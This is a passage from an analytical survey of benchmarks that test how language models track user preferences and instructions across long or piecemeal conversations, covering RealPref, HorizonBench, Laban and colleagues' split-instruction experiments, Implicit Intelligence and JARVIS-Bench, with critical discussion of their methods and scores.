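The simulated users are a more serious limitation. Guo and colleagues showed people pairs of indirect conversations, one from RealPref and one from PrefEval, without saying which was which. The judges found the RealPref conversation more consistent and plausible 69% of the time and the PrefEval one 13% of the time. RealPref is therefore the better imitation, although its designers acknowledge that they used a newer model to write it. The comparison doesn't show that real users hint at their preferences in this way. RealPref's users also never change their preferences, and those preferences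 never depend on circumstances. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) starts from the daily traces of real users instead.

### Preferences that follow from other preferences

Each user's three extra preferences never appear in the conversations. One user prefers street food to classic fine dining, quirky guesthouses to hotel chains, and unconventional makeup to the ordinary kind. GPT-4.1 inferred that she would also prefer independent films to formulaic blockbusters. The test prompt is a request for something to watch, and the reply is marked against that inference.

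All the models did worse on the inferred preferences than on the original ones, but a reminder helped. With a reminder, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored higher on the inferred preferences than they did on the original preferences without one. The GPT-5 models also improved but didn't reach that level.

A low mark here may not be a fault. Plenty of people who avoid chain hotels enjoy blockbusters. The designers checked that each inference was reasonable, partly by giving someone the original preferences and asking which of several options would suit the user. This shows that the inference is the best available guess, but it could still be wrong. An assistant that recommends a popular film to this user may be cautious about guessing her tastes.

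### Reminders, worked examples and retrieval

RealPref also compared three remedies, all with scattered experiences: a reminder, three worked examples with reasoning, and retrieval of the five past turns closest in meaning to the request.

The reminder, worked examples and retrieval helped the GPT-5 models about equally at 142,000 tokens with most of the filler at the end. Retrieval helped most for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at that length, and for the GPT-5 models at 247,000 tokens. The prompts for worked examples and retrieval both begin with the reminder sentence, so the similar gains for the GPT-5 models at 142,000 tokens suggest that the reminder accounted for most of the improvement there.

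The retrieval method also lengthened the input, adding about 1,200 tokens to a history of 147,000. Its benefit therefore came from repeating evidence close to the request, much like the second copy of the maths problem that helped the models recover in Zhang and colleagues' position experiment. The reminder added only 35 tokens to the input, but it lengthened DeepSeek-V4-Pro's replies by nearly half, from an average of 638 tokens to 931.

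In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared this kind of retrieval with Mem0, software that extracts notes from conversations and retrieves those instead. Qwen3-235B wrote the replies at 142,000 tokens and received these average marks for awareness:

| Method | Direct statement | Hint by tone | Scattered experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of past turns | 4.45 | 3.89 | 3.70 |
| Mem0 notes | 4.48 | 4.22 | 4.29 |

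The two methods retrieved direct statements equally well, but notes kept more of the hints. A question about staying active may not look much like a turn about a flash mob, but it closely matches a note that the user enjoys dancing more than the gym. Qwen3-235B didn't have to infer that preference because GPT-5 mini, which is stronger on this test, had read the conversations and written the notes. Part of the gain may therefore come from using a better model for that step.

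### Whether length and hints compound

An assistant faces both problems when it has months of chat history in which the user rarely states preferences directly. RealPref shows that each problem can lower a capable model's scores, but not whether a long history lowers scores more when users hint at their preferences than when they state them.

Testing whether the problems of long histories and hints add up or compound requires scores for both plain statements and hints, in both short and long histories. In an invented example, a model follows plain statements 90% of the time and hints 60% of the time in short histories, and hints 25% of the time in long ones. If it follows plain statements 55% of the time in long histories, length lowers both scores by 35 points and the two problems merely add up. If it follows them 80% of the time, length lowers the score for statements by 10 points and the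 score for hints by 35, so the problems compound. Guo and colleagues did not test plain statements in long histories without a remedy. They varied the form only at 37,000 tokens and the length only with scattered experiences, so they tested eight of the 20 combinations of four forms and five settings up to 142,000 tokens without a remedy.

The Mem0 experiment covers a few more combinations, but only with retrieval. Qwen3-235B showed no significant difference between the forms at 37,000 tokens without retrieval. At 142,000 tokens with retrieved turns, its awareness score was 0.75 lower for scattered experiences than for direct statements. The longer context may have caused this difference. It seems at least as likely that the model used preferences only when it had retrieval, so the way the user expressed them could matter only then.

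PrefEval comes closer to a complete design, because Zhao and colleagues tested all three of its forms at a range of lengths with six models. They concluded that the indirect forms were harder even in short inputs, which leaves open whether the gap widens as the input grows. Every model also had a reminder, so the results don't apply to an assistant that must think of the preference without one.

The forms didn't have a consistent order of difficulty either. Claude and Llama models struggled more when the user mentioned the preference during a chat about something else, and Mistral models struggled more when the user revealed it by accepting and rejecting suggestions. If implicitness were a single kind of difficulty, the order should have been the same for all the models. PrefEval's design therefore doesn't fill RealPref's gap, and attention theory's prediction that models lose accuracy on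 hints sooner than on statements as the history grows is still untested for preferences.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) more cleanly isolated the effect of how users express their preferences. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, about 163,000 tokens per user, then rewrote only the messages that express preferences and the replies to them, leaving everything else, including the questions, unchanged. Whatever the wording, the models tended to rely on preferences the user no longer held.

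That tendency is a separate problem, so its persistence doesn't show whether a long history reduces accuracy more when preferences are hinted at than when they are stated. Li and colleagues' survey of earlier tests lists both PrefEval and PersonaMem-v2 as not varying their sources of difficulty independently. That is a little unfair to PrefEval, which did test combinations of preference form and context length.

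### When the user's life changes

HorizonBench is mainly about changes in user preferences. In one example, a user enjoys philosophical discussion in the Socratic style, with questions instead of answers. She then becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct frameworks, but never tells the assistant. Months later, she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. One of the five possible replies suits her new preference, and another suits her old one.

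The researchers tested 25 models in the November 2026 version. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When a preference had changed, all 25 models picked the outdated one in more of their wrong answers than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. The difference was significant for 23 models.

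Two of the newest models did no better with only the relevant conversations than with the full history, so length was not the main obstacle for them. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Retrieval didn't help. Selecting past turns by matching words, by similarity of meaning or by recency lowered accuracy for every model, and Mem0 only matched the accuracy of the full history. A search can find the promotion and the old preference, but the user never mentions the new preference in the conversation about the promotion.

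How far this counts as a failure depends on what the model could have known. Some histories contain later conversations that express the new preference. In others, the promotion may be the only clue, and many new chief executives would keep their taste for Socratic discussion. In a 13-week study by HorizonBench's designers, 160 people rated their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by a change of the kind that HorizonBench simulates, in which two to five of six related ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that kept to the old preference after an event would therefore usually be right.

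HorizonBench's selection of questions also lowers scores. It includes only questions that five models all answered wrongly without the history. This stops models from scoring well through common sense, but it favours questions whose right answer models are unlikely to choose. The results are therefore better evidence that models keep applying users' old preferences than that they would serve half of their users badly.

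### The same user in 1,000 or 128,000 tokens

Gu (2026), in *Long Context, Less Focus*, tested the effect of context length on eight models, some newer than GPT-5, such as GPT-5.2. A language model wrote a background for each simulated user, with explicit preferences and requirements, and repeatedly extended it. The user then made a vague request, such as asking for a few communication modules for connected devices, and the tested model chose among five answers. One met all the user's requirements. The others dropped a requirement, ignored the background, added an invented detail or were badly organized.

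| Model | 1K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.36% | 76.82% | 68.21% | 58.07% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.08% | 56.95% | 63.58% | 52.26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.42% | 58.94% | 56.95% | 49.03% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.38% | 37.09% | 38.41% | 38.07% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.03% | 26.49% | 28.48% | 8.39% |

GPT-5.2 lost 17 points between the shortest and longest inputs, and the other two leading models lost 18 and 21. These declines are larger than the margin of error, which is about 8 points for a score near 50% because there are only 156 questions at each length from 64,000 tokens upward. Smaller changes aren't reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained almost 7 points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, which doesn't fit Gu's statement that accuracy falls steadily with length. Llama's last score is far below the 20% expected from guessing, so the model was probably failing to give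 usable answers.

Gu also recorded which wrong options the models chose. Combined with Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy, the figures imply that it chose the option with a missing requirement in about 15% of all cases at 1,000 tokens and 12% at 128,000. The share for the badly organized option rose from about 3% to 20%, and for the one with an invented detail from 2% to 9%. Gemini almost never chose the option that ignored the user's background at either length.

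Long inputs seem to have made the model compare the options less carefully. Most of its lost accuracy did not come from failing to retrieve the user's preferences. For example, one badly organized option asks for both a concise answer and exhaustive technical detail, a contradiction that a reader can spot without knowing anything about the user. These errors also matter to users, but better retrieval of their preferences wouldn't necessarily fix them.

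### Clues in pictures and sounds

Some hints about a user aren't in the user's words. A user may never mention a cat, but pet supplies keep appearing at the edge of selfies and meowing can be heard in the background of voice messages. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether models notice such hints, using 20 simulated users and 2,674 multiple-choice questions. The explicit questions concern things the user said or put in the foreground, and the implicit ones concern recurring background details.

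Other models first described the pictures and recordings in text, and the model under test then received the whole history in that form. These are the average scores over the questions that had an answer, with four options each:

| Reader | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 76.9% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.4% | 37.5% |
| People | 83.2% | 82.8% |

Without the history, the two models scored 26% to 28% on the implicit questions, so the full record added only about 10 to 13 points. The text descriptions must have lost some background details, since more detailed descriptions recovered some of the evidence. But people who read the history as text did almost equally well on both kinds of question, so the text still contained many of the clues. The explicit and implicit questions are not matched pairs, so some of the gap may come from differences between them. However, when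 given clean statements of the same clues, Qwen3.6-35B scored 85.0% on the explicit questions and 80.8% on the implicit ones, so those differences don't explain most of the gap.

A separate set of questions had no answer in the history, so the right choice was to decline. GPT-5.4-mini declined 71.5% of the time in the implicit set but only 16.7% of the time in the explicit one. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B also declined more often in the implicit set (95.8%) than in the explicit one (48.4%). In the explicit set, both models were better at recalling what was in the history but also much more likely to claim memories it didn't support.

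## Instructions given in pieces or left unsaid

Users can spread a task's requirements over several messages or leave some unsaid, just as they can with preferences. A user may ask for a restaurant near the station, add in the next message that there will be six people, and mention only in the third that their train leaves at 9:40. Or the user may never mention the train, because it is in a calendar the assistant can open. These details are facts about the task rather than matters of taste, and the model doesn't have to remember anything from months ago to use them. Such tasks are easier to score than preferences, because many have a right answer that a program can check.

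### One problem in five messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that models usually do well and split each instruction into pieces. One was a school maths problem, which a simulated user revealed one piece at a time:

1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour.
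4. He wants 60.
5. Every 15 minutes, two of them melt.

Jay makes 20 an hour and loses eight, a net gain of 12, so he needs five hours. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and wording it to fit the conversation. The model under test could ask a question, discuss the problem or give an answer, and nobody told it that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so it could make several attempts.

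The researchers ran 600 instructions of six kinds on 15 models, ten times each. Scores averaged 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces than when they received it all at once. Every model lost at least a third of its score, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two that reasoned before answering.

Splitting an instruction also rewords it, and some information might get lost on the way. To check this, the researchers gave the models all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study on whole instructions:

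| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Database queries | 97.3% | 94.9% | 43.8% |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Maths problems | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| Captions for tables | 54.8% | 56.9% | 46.2% |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2% | 31.8% | 24.9% |

The 15 models scored 95.1% as high with the list as with the original instruction. The list consists of the same reworded pieces, so if the rewording had caused the loss, the models would have done badly with the list too. The 95.1% is partly a result of selection, because the researchers had discarded instructions for which the list scores were less than 80% as high as the original scores. This doesn't weaken the comparison, because the selection only ensures that the pieces contain what the task needs. The comparison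 can't rule out errors by the simulated user, who reworded the pieces in each conversation, so the researchers read 200 conversations and found that such errors had spoiled about 2%.

Context rot is not a plausible cause either. Except for the summaries, which draw on about 20 documents, the conversations consist of a few short messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse when the researchers split an instruction into just two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference.

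### From reliable to hit or miss

Laban and colleagues used the ten runs to separate two ways of losing accuracy. For each instruction, they defined a model's aptitude, or what it can do on a good run, as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Suppose two models each average 60% on ten problems. The first always solves the same six and never the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves each of nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

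Splitting instructions into pieces lowered models' aptitude by 16% on average and raised their unreliability by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

"Unreliability" is a slightly misleading name on pass-or-fail tasks, because a model that solves a problem on six runs out of ten gets an unreliability of 100 for it, whatever caused the four failures. The result therefore means that splitting an instruction seldom makes a problem unsolvable but often makes success uncertain where it was nearly certain before, so one good answer gives a user little reason to expect another. It isn't evidence of a special instability in conversation.

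Lowering a setting called temperature makes a model's choice of words less random. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on whole instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8, but on split instructions it was still about 30. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Building on a wrong guess

Laban and colleagues suspect that models answer too early and then rely on that answer. Suppose a model has been told everything about Jay except the melting. It divides 60 by 20 and answers three hours. When the user mentions the melting, the model will get five hours if it starts again. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them. It would then answer 4.2 hours, overlooking the snowballs that melt during those 1.2 hours.

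In maths and programming conversations, the average score was 30.9% when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4% when it first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the problems that models try to answer early may also be harder. Correct programs were also 27% longer when the model had written them over several turns, which suggests that they contained leftover code from earlier drafts.

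Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the user restated all the pieces in one last message. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%. The model averaged 90.9% when the same pieces were the only message. The last message contains everything the model needs in both cases, so the earlier conversation must account for the 14-point difference. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to collect everything they have told it, and to paste the result into a new conversation.

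Translation was the one task without this loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. New sentences add text to translate but don't make the earlier translation wrong, so answering early does no harm.

### Removing the model's own replies

If a model's early answers mislead it, deleting them should help. In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using five models on the same set of tasks. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged." The model then wrote its final answer again.

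Deleting the five models' replies raised their average score from 55.0% to 57.7%. Splitting the instructions had lowered it by 18.6 points, so the deletion recovered about a seventh of the loss.

This small average combines large gains and losses. Scores for calls to software tools rose by 22 points, while scores for programming fell by 13. In a programming task, a model's earlier replies contain drafts it can correct, so deleting them probably discards useful work. Shortening the history did the same in Mittal's experiments on step count. On pass-or-fail tasks, half of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures. The length of the replies made little difference. In a smaller sample, repeating "Acknowledged." to the length of the original reply gave almost the same gain as using it once.

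The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had lowered the score. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though most individual replacements changed nothing. How far back the replaced reply was made little difference. These figures exaggerate the effect, because conversations chosen for going badly will often go better on a second try. In a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the edited versions still scored 8.5 points higher on average than reruns that kept the original reply.

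When the model's replies were deleted but the user's pieces stayed scattered over several messages, most of the loss remained. Restating the pieces while keeping the replies recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. The two experiments used different mixes of models and tasks, and the restatement gave GPT-4o an extra attempt, so the fractions are not strictly comparable. Still, the scattering probably matters at least as much as the model's early guesses.

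### The user's habits and the model's assumptions

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, defend the model's early guess. Developers train assistants to be helpful and discourage evasive replies, so when a request is incomplete, the model answers as it would for a typical user. This causes trouble when the user isn't typical. Suppose the assistant suggests a slow tasting menu and the user replies only, "Our train is at 9:40." Some people would mean that the menu sounds good if the kitchen is quick, while others would mean that the suggestion is useless. The simulated users in Laban and colleagues' test add the next fact without ever objecting to a wrong guess, which a model can easily mistake for approval.

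In February 2026, Liu and colleagues tested a remedy based on this idea. A second model, which they call a mediator, reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant sees only the rewritten version. The mediator follows rules that another model extracted from a few failed conversations. One rule is to assume that a user who hasn't approved an answer is dissatisfied with it. These are the averages over four tasks:

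| Model | Whole instruction | One piece per message | Rewritten by the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper reports 92.7% for GPT-5.2 on whole instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1%.) The researchers also put the pieces in a natural order, so a confusing order can't explain the losses.

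Ordinary memory tools barely helped. With GPT-4o-mini, summarizing the conversation raised the score by one point, and retrieval with Mem0 raised it by three. This is unsurprising because the model hadn't lost any of the pieces, so even an assistant with perfect memory could fail this way.

The mediator's success is weak evidence that users' habits are the cause. Rewriting also gathers the pieces into one message and hides the assistant's earlier replies, so every explanation discussed so far predicts an improvement. Under one of the published rules, the mediator must ignore what the AI said. The simulated users also had no individual habits to learn, because the benchmark gives them all much the same way of talking.

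Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models and better training cannot close the gap by themselves, because users leave out information that no model can recover. This may well be true of many real conversations, but in this benchmark the user has supplied everything by the last message, and the results with the bulleted list show that this information is enough. The paper also reports a constant loss of about 60% across models, but Laban and colleagues' models kept about 60% of their score and lost about 40%.

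### Training a model on its own better answers

Three months later, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *FOUND IN CONVERSATION*, nearly closed the gap by training. Their method has two stages:

1. The model trains on example conversations in which the assistant holds back, or asks for a specific missing detail, until it has all the pieces.
2. The model then learns from itself. One copy sees all the pieces in a single message, and another goes through the conversation. At the final answer, training adjusts the second copy so that the probabilities it gives to each next token move closer to those of the first.

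No stronger model supplied answers, although GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini helped to prepare the example conversations. The results on maths problems were as follows:

| Model | All pieces in one message | One per message, before training | One per message, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
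| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores. Evidently they could already solve the problems but failed to do so in conversation, which is why Chen and colleagues call the gap behavioural. When Llama 3.2 3B was instead taught by the larger Llama 3.1 8B, its score fell to 30.7%, which fits the view that these models don't lack knowledge.

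The first stage alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 55.6%, so learning to wait accounted for about 40% of the total gain. The rest came from learning to give the right final answer after receiving the instructions in pieces. Premature guessing therefore explains only part of the lost accuracy, which is consistent with the modest effect of deleting the model's replies.

The training made the models less accurate on problems that arrived in one message as a list. Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.6 points, and the larger models lost less than five. After a little extra training on the answer format, the maths-trained models also improved greatly on database queries and calls to software tools, so what they had learned applied beyond school maths.

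All the trained models have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The test also especially favors models that wait for more information, because its simulated user always provides the missing facts eventually. A real user who has asked for a restaurant may say nothing more, and the assistant then has to ask about the train or look for it.

### Requirements that nobody states

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether models look for what a request leaves unsaid. In each of its 205 scenarios, an agent (a model that can take actions) carries out a request on a simulated iPhone. The request sounds simple but has a catch that the agent can discover by checking the phone. The catch is an unstated goal in 70 scenarios, a risk of irreversible harm in 56, a privacy or security concern in 46, and an accessibility need in 33.

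In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. The obvious solution, pairing and connecting the AirPods, would leave two problems. The phone is playing in stereo, so each person would hear only one channel, and the user's sound balance is set far to the right, so one earbud would be much quieter. Switching to mono sends both channels to both earbuds but also pauses the podcast.

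To pass, the agent has to connect the right AirPods, switch to mono, centre the balance and leave the podcast playing. GPT-5 passed. After connecting the AirPods, it checked the phone's audio settings without being told to, fixed both problems and restarted the podcast. Across 11 models, agents switched to mono in 89% of attempts but also centred the balance in only 11%.

Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone from a text file written for each scenario. The file lists the apps and settings, their current state, the available actions and the rules for what each action does. When GPT-5 switched on mono sound, Claude checked the rules, recorded the new setting and marked the podcast as paused. The agent sees the request and the available actions but not the rules, and it has to use an action to learn the state of anything. It has up to 50 steps. GPT-5.2 then compares the phone's final state and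 the agent's actions with a list of pass conditions. When the researchers repeated identical actions, Claude's simulation gave the same result 93% of the time, so the simulator may have caused a few of the passes and failures.

These are some of the scores of the 16 models. The last column gives the average share of conditions met per scenario:

| Model | Scenarios passed | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|
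| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% | 37.8% |

The best model scored 48.3% on scenarios deliberately selected to be hard, so it wouldn't necessarily mishandle half of ordinary requests. While writing the scenarios, the researchers had a model make them harder until a leading model failed. They then kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so every catch was possible to find. Comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute scores, though the margin of error is about seven points for the best models. GPT-5 did clearly better than its successor GPT-5.1, so newer models aren't always better at this. Extra reasoning raised the scores of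 GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 points and didn't help the other models.

Many of the failures happened because the agent didn't check. In one scenario, a user asks for captions during a lecture, and the agent turns them on for the iPhone, although the sound is going to an Apple TV. In another, 68% of agents archived old documents without checking their review status, and so archived files that were awaiting a legal decision. As with RealPref's scattered hints, the evidence was available, but nothing in the request pointed to it.

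Some of the pass conditions are debatable. An agent passes if it centres the user's uneven sound balance, even if it never mentions the change, but the user may have chosen that balance on purpose, perhaps because of weaker hearing in one ear. A considerate person would probably ask first, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave the agents no way to ask questions, reasoning that many automated assistants have to work without interrupting anyone.

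### Later models and messages sent mid-task

The newest models lose less accuracy when instructions are split, but they still lose some. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 dropped 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. Comparing the newer models with the 28-point drop for GPT-4o in Laban and colleagues' original experiment would exaggerate the progress. Luna had the smallest drop of the five models even though Grok scored higher on whole instructions, so a model's score on complete tasks is a poor guide to how well it handles instructions given over a conversation.

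The *Leaderboards* from Labelbox, where Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work, cover how 30 models handle unstated requirements. Labelbox last updated them in March 2026, six months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

When OpenAI introduced that model, it acknowledged a related fault in earlier ones. If a user sent a further instruction while the model was working, such as a correction or a changed requirement, the model sometimes treated it as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. In the restaurant case, a model might respond to "make it somewhere quiet" by finding a quiet restaurant across town that seats four. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra adds the new requirement to the old ones and can answer a side question without dropping the main task.

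The announcement gives no measurements for this claim. The situation it describes is also somewhat easier than Jay's snowballs, because the user's first message contains a task the model can start. OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra is better at deciding when to ask questions. It fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the result. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can continue with other parts of the work while it waits for a reply. If none comes, it makes sensible assumptions on minor points but holds off on consequential decisions.

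## Tests against real people's own answers

Researchers can ask real people what they want, instead of deciding it for them as they must with invented users. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*. Participants in their test, JARVIS-Bench, kept a log of their days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their own preferences. A model reads each participant's log and has to pick the same answers that participant did.

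### A month of logs, half written by a model

Participants used a phone app to record meals, work, sleep, shopping, travel and other events for 28 to 44 days, sometimes with photographs and notes on their mood. Seventy people enrolled and 42 remained in the final test. Of the other 28, 14 had logged too little, six had not finished the survey, and eight did not confirm that their finished record resembled their own life. Three quarters of the participants were in the United States. The results therefore describe a small group of people who were willing to log their lives for at least four weeks.

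Real logs have gaps, and GPT-5 mini filled them with synthetic events in three steps:

1. It read the participant's profile and all 100 survey answers, and wrote a deliberately vague summary of the person's preferences that named no question or option.
2. Using that summary, it planned each day around the real events and decided which events would hint at which preferences.
3. It wrote the new events so that preferences showed only in behaviour, such as a late dinner or a change in the order of errands.

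The finished records average about 440 events per person, roughly half of them synthetic. The real entries stayed as the participants wrote them.

### What each kind of information added

JARVIS-Bench tested 54 models at five levels of information. The persona in the table is a profile based on what participants wrote about themselves, and the survey summary is the one from step 1.

| Information given to the model | Average of 54 models | GPT-6 Astra |
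|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| First 14 days of the log | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Full log | 47.2% | 55.0% |
| Full log and persona | 50.7% | 58.9% |
| Full log, persona and survey summary | 61.7% | 73.2% |

Given only the question, the models scored above the 25% expected from random guessing, presumably because some answers are more common than others. GPT-6 Astra scored highest both with the full log alone and with everything added.

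A full log averages about 75,000 tokens, at least twice as many as its first 14 days. Even so, 50 of the 54 models did better with the full log. These are some of the changes:

| Model | First 14 days | Full log | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.0% | 54.0% | +4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.2% | 55.0% | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.8% | 49.1% | +1.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 38.2% | 38.2% | 0.0 |
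| GPT-5 Mini | 42.9% | 41.8% | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 44.7% | 43.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 32.8% | −10.7 |

The drops for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini are small enough to be chance, as are many of the individual gains. The 50 gains are also not independent, because all the models were tested on the same 42 people. Only Qwen3.5-9B clearly did worse with the full log than with no information. Length is probably not the whole reason, because it scored even lower (30.8%) on a shorter log that covered the same weeks without the synthetic events. JARVIS-Bench counts skipped and unreadable answers as wrong, which may explain part of the drop.

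### Added history is also added evidence

Most experiments on context rot lengthen the input with filler, but a longer record of a real person's life also adds evidence about that person. A record that covers only March includes the steak, while one that runs through May also includes the burger and the lentil curry. The extra text may also make each clue harder to find. More context can therefore help or hurt an assistant with memory, depending on whether the new evidence helps more than the added clutter hurts.

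JARVIS-Bench measures only the net effect of adding more of the log. The first 14 days of the log raised the average score by 10.6 points, and the remaining two to four weeks raised it by only 1.8 more. The later weeks may mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed, or the longer input may have cancelled part of their benefit. Padding the first 14 days with irrelevant events to the length of the full log would help distinguish between these explanations.

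In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected three months of real activity records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and had models predict what each user did next, such as liking a video or buying a product. They measured how well Qwen3-235B separated the actions users took from those they didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with another user's history. Another user's history also lengthened the input but didn't help, so the benefit came from evidence about the person being predicted.

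However, for 66 users with very long records, including more of their own history by expanding the input from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens did not consistently improve the predictions. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three open models fill in a personality questionnaire on behalf of Facebook users. Giving the models more of a user's posts did not systematically reduce their errors either. The posts may contain little information about many of the traits in the questionnaire, in which case adding more of them is close to adding filler.

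### How much came from the real events

JARVIS-Bench's synthetic events are not neutral padding either, because the model that wrote them had a summary of the survey answers in front of it. To see how much they contributed, the designers removed them and tested four models again. These are the results without the persona or the summary:

| Model | Question alone | Real events only | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
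| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

For the first three models in the table, the real events added 3 to 5 points to their question-only scores, while the full log added 11 to 14. Removing the synthetic events therefore eliminated more than half of the benefit, so the 12-point average gain from the full log is a poor measure of how much a month of real behaviour reveals. The designers conclude that the synthetic events make the evidence denser but don't create it, which is a more generous reading than the table supports.

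The designers also had a different model, Qwen3.6-Plus, write new summaries and synthetic events for 15 participants. Five tested models kept the same ranking, which is good evidence that GPT-5 mini's writing style didn't determine the results. This check doesn't resolve the objection above, because Qwen3.6-Plus had also read the survey answers.

This is consistent with the point about added evidence, since planted clues are also evidence. Most models were able to use additional clues despite the longer input.

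### Missing evidence or missed evidence

Adding the survey summary raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 58.9% to 73.2%. Part of the gain probably came from preferences that were visible in the log but that the model had failed to infer. The summary also supplies new information. For example, if a participant prefers the window seat on trains but took no train that month, no reader could learn this from the log, but a summary written from the survey answers might mention that the participant likes views while travelling.

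The summary helps a lot by itself. Gemini 3 Pro scored 61.7% with the persona, the summary and only the real events, compared with 49.1% with the full log and no persona or summary.

To tell whether the log lacked the evidence or the model overlooked it, researchers would need to measure what a careful person can infer from the same log. JARVIS-Bench reports no such baseline, on the grounds that a stranger cannot know participants' preferences better than they do themselves. That is true, but a stranger's score would still show how much the log reveals, much as RealPref's human readers showed that its hints were clear enough.

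The Kuaishou study included a baseline of this kind, in which three people attempted the models' prediction tasks using a searchable copy of the users' records. They averaged 56.1 out of 100, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6. The 11.5-point gap is approximate because the people worked on a smaller sample of the tasks, but it suggests that the records contained evidence the models had missed.

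The highest realistic score on JARVIS-Bench is also below 100%, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Park, Zou and colleagues surveyed 1,052 US adults and repeated the questions two weeks later (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). On the main social survey, 79.5% of the answers matched. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), with more than 2,000 people, 81.7% matched.

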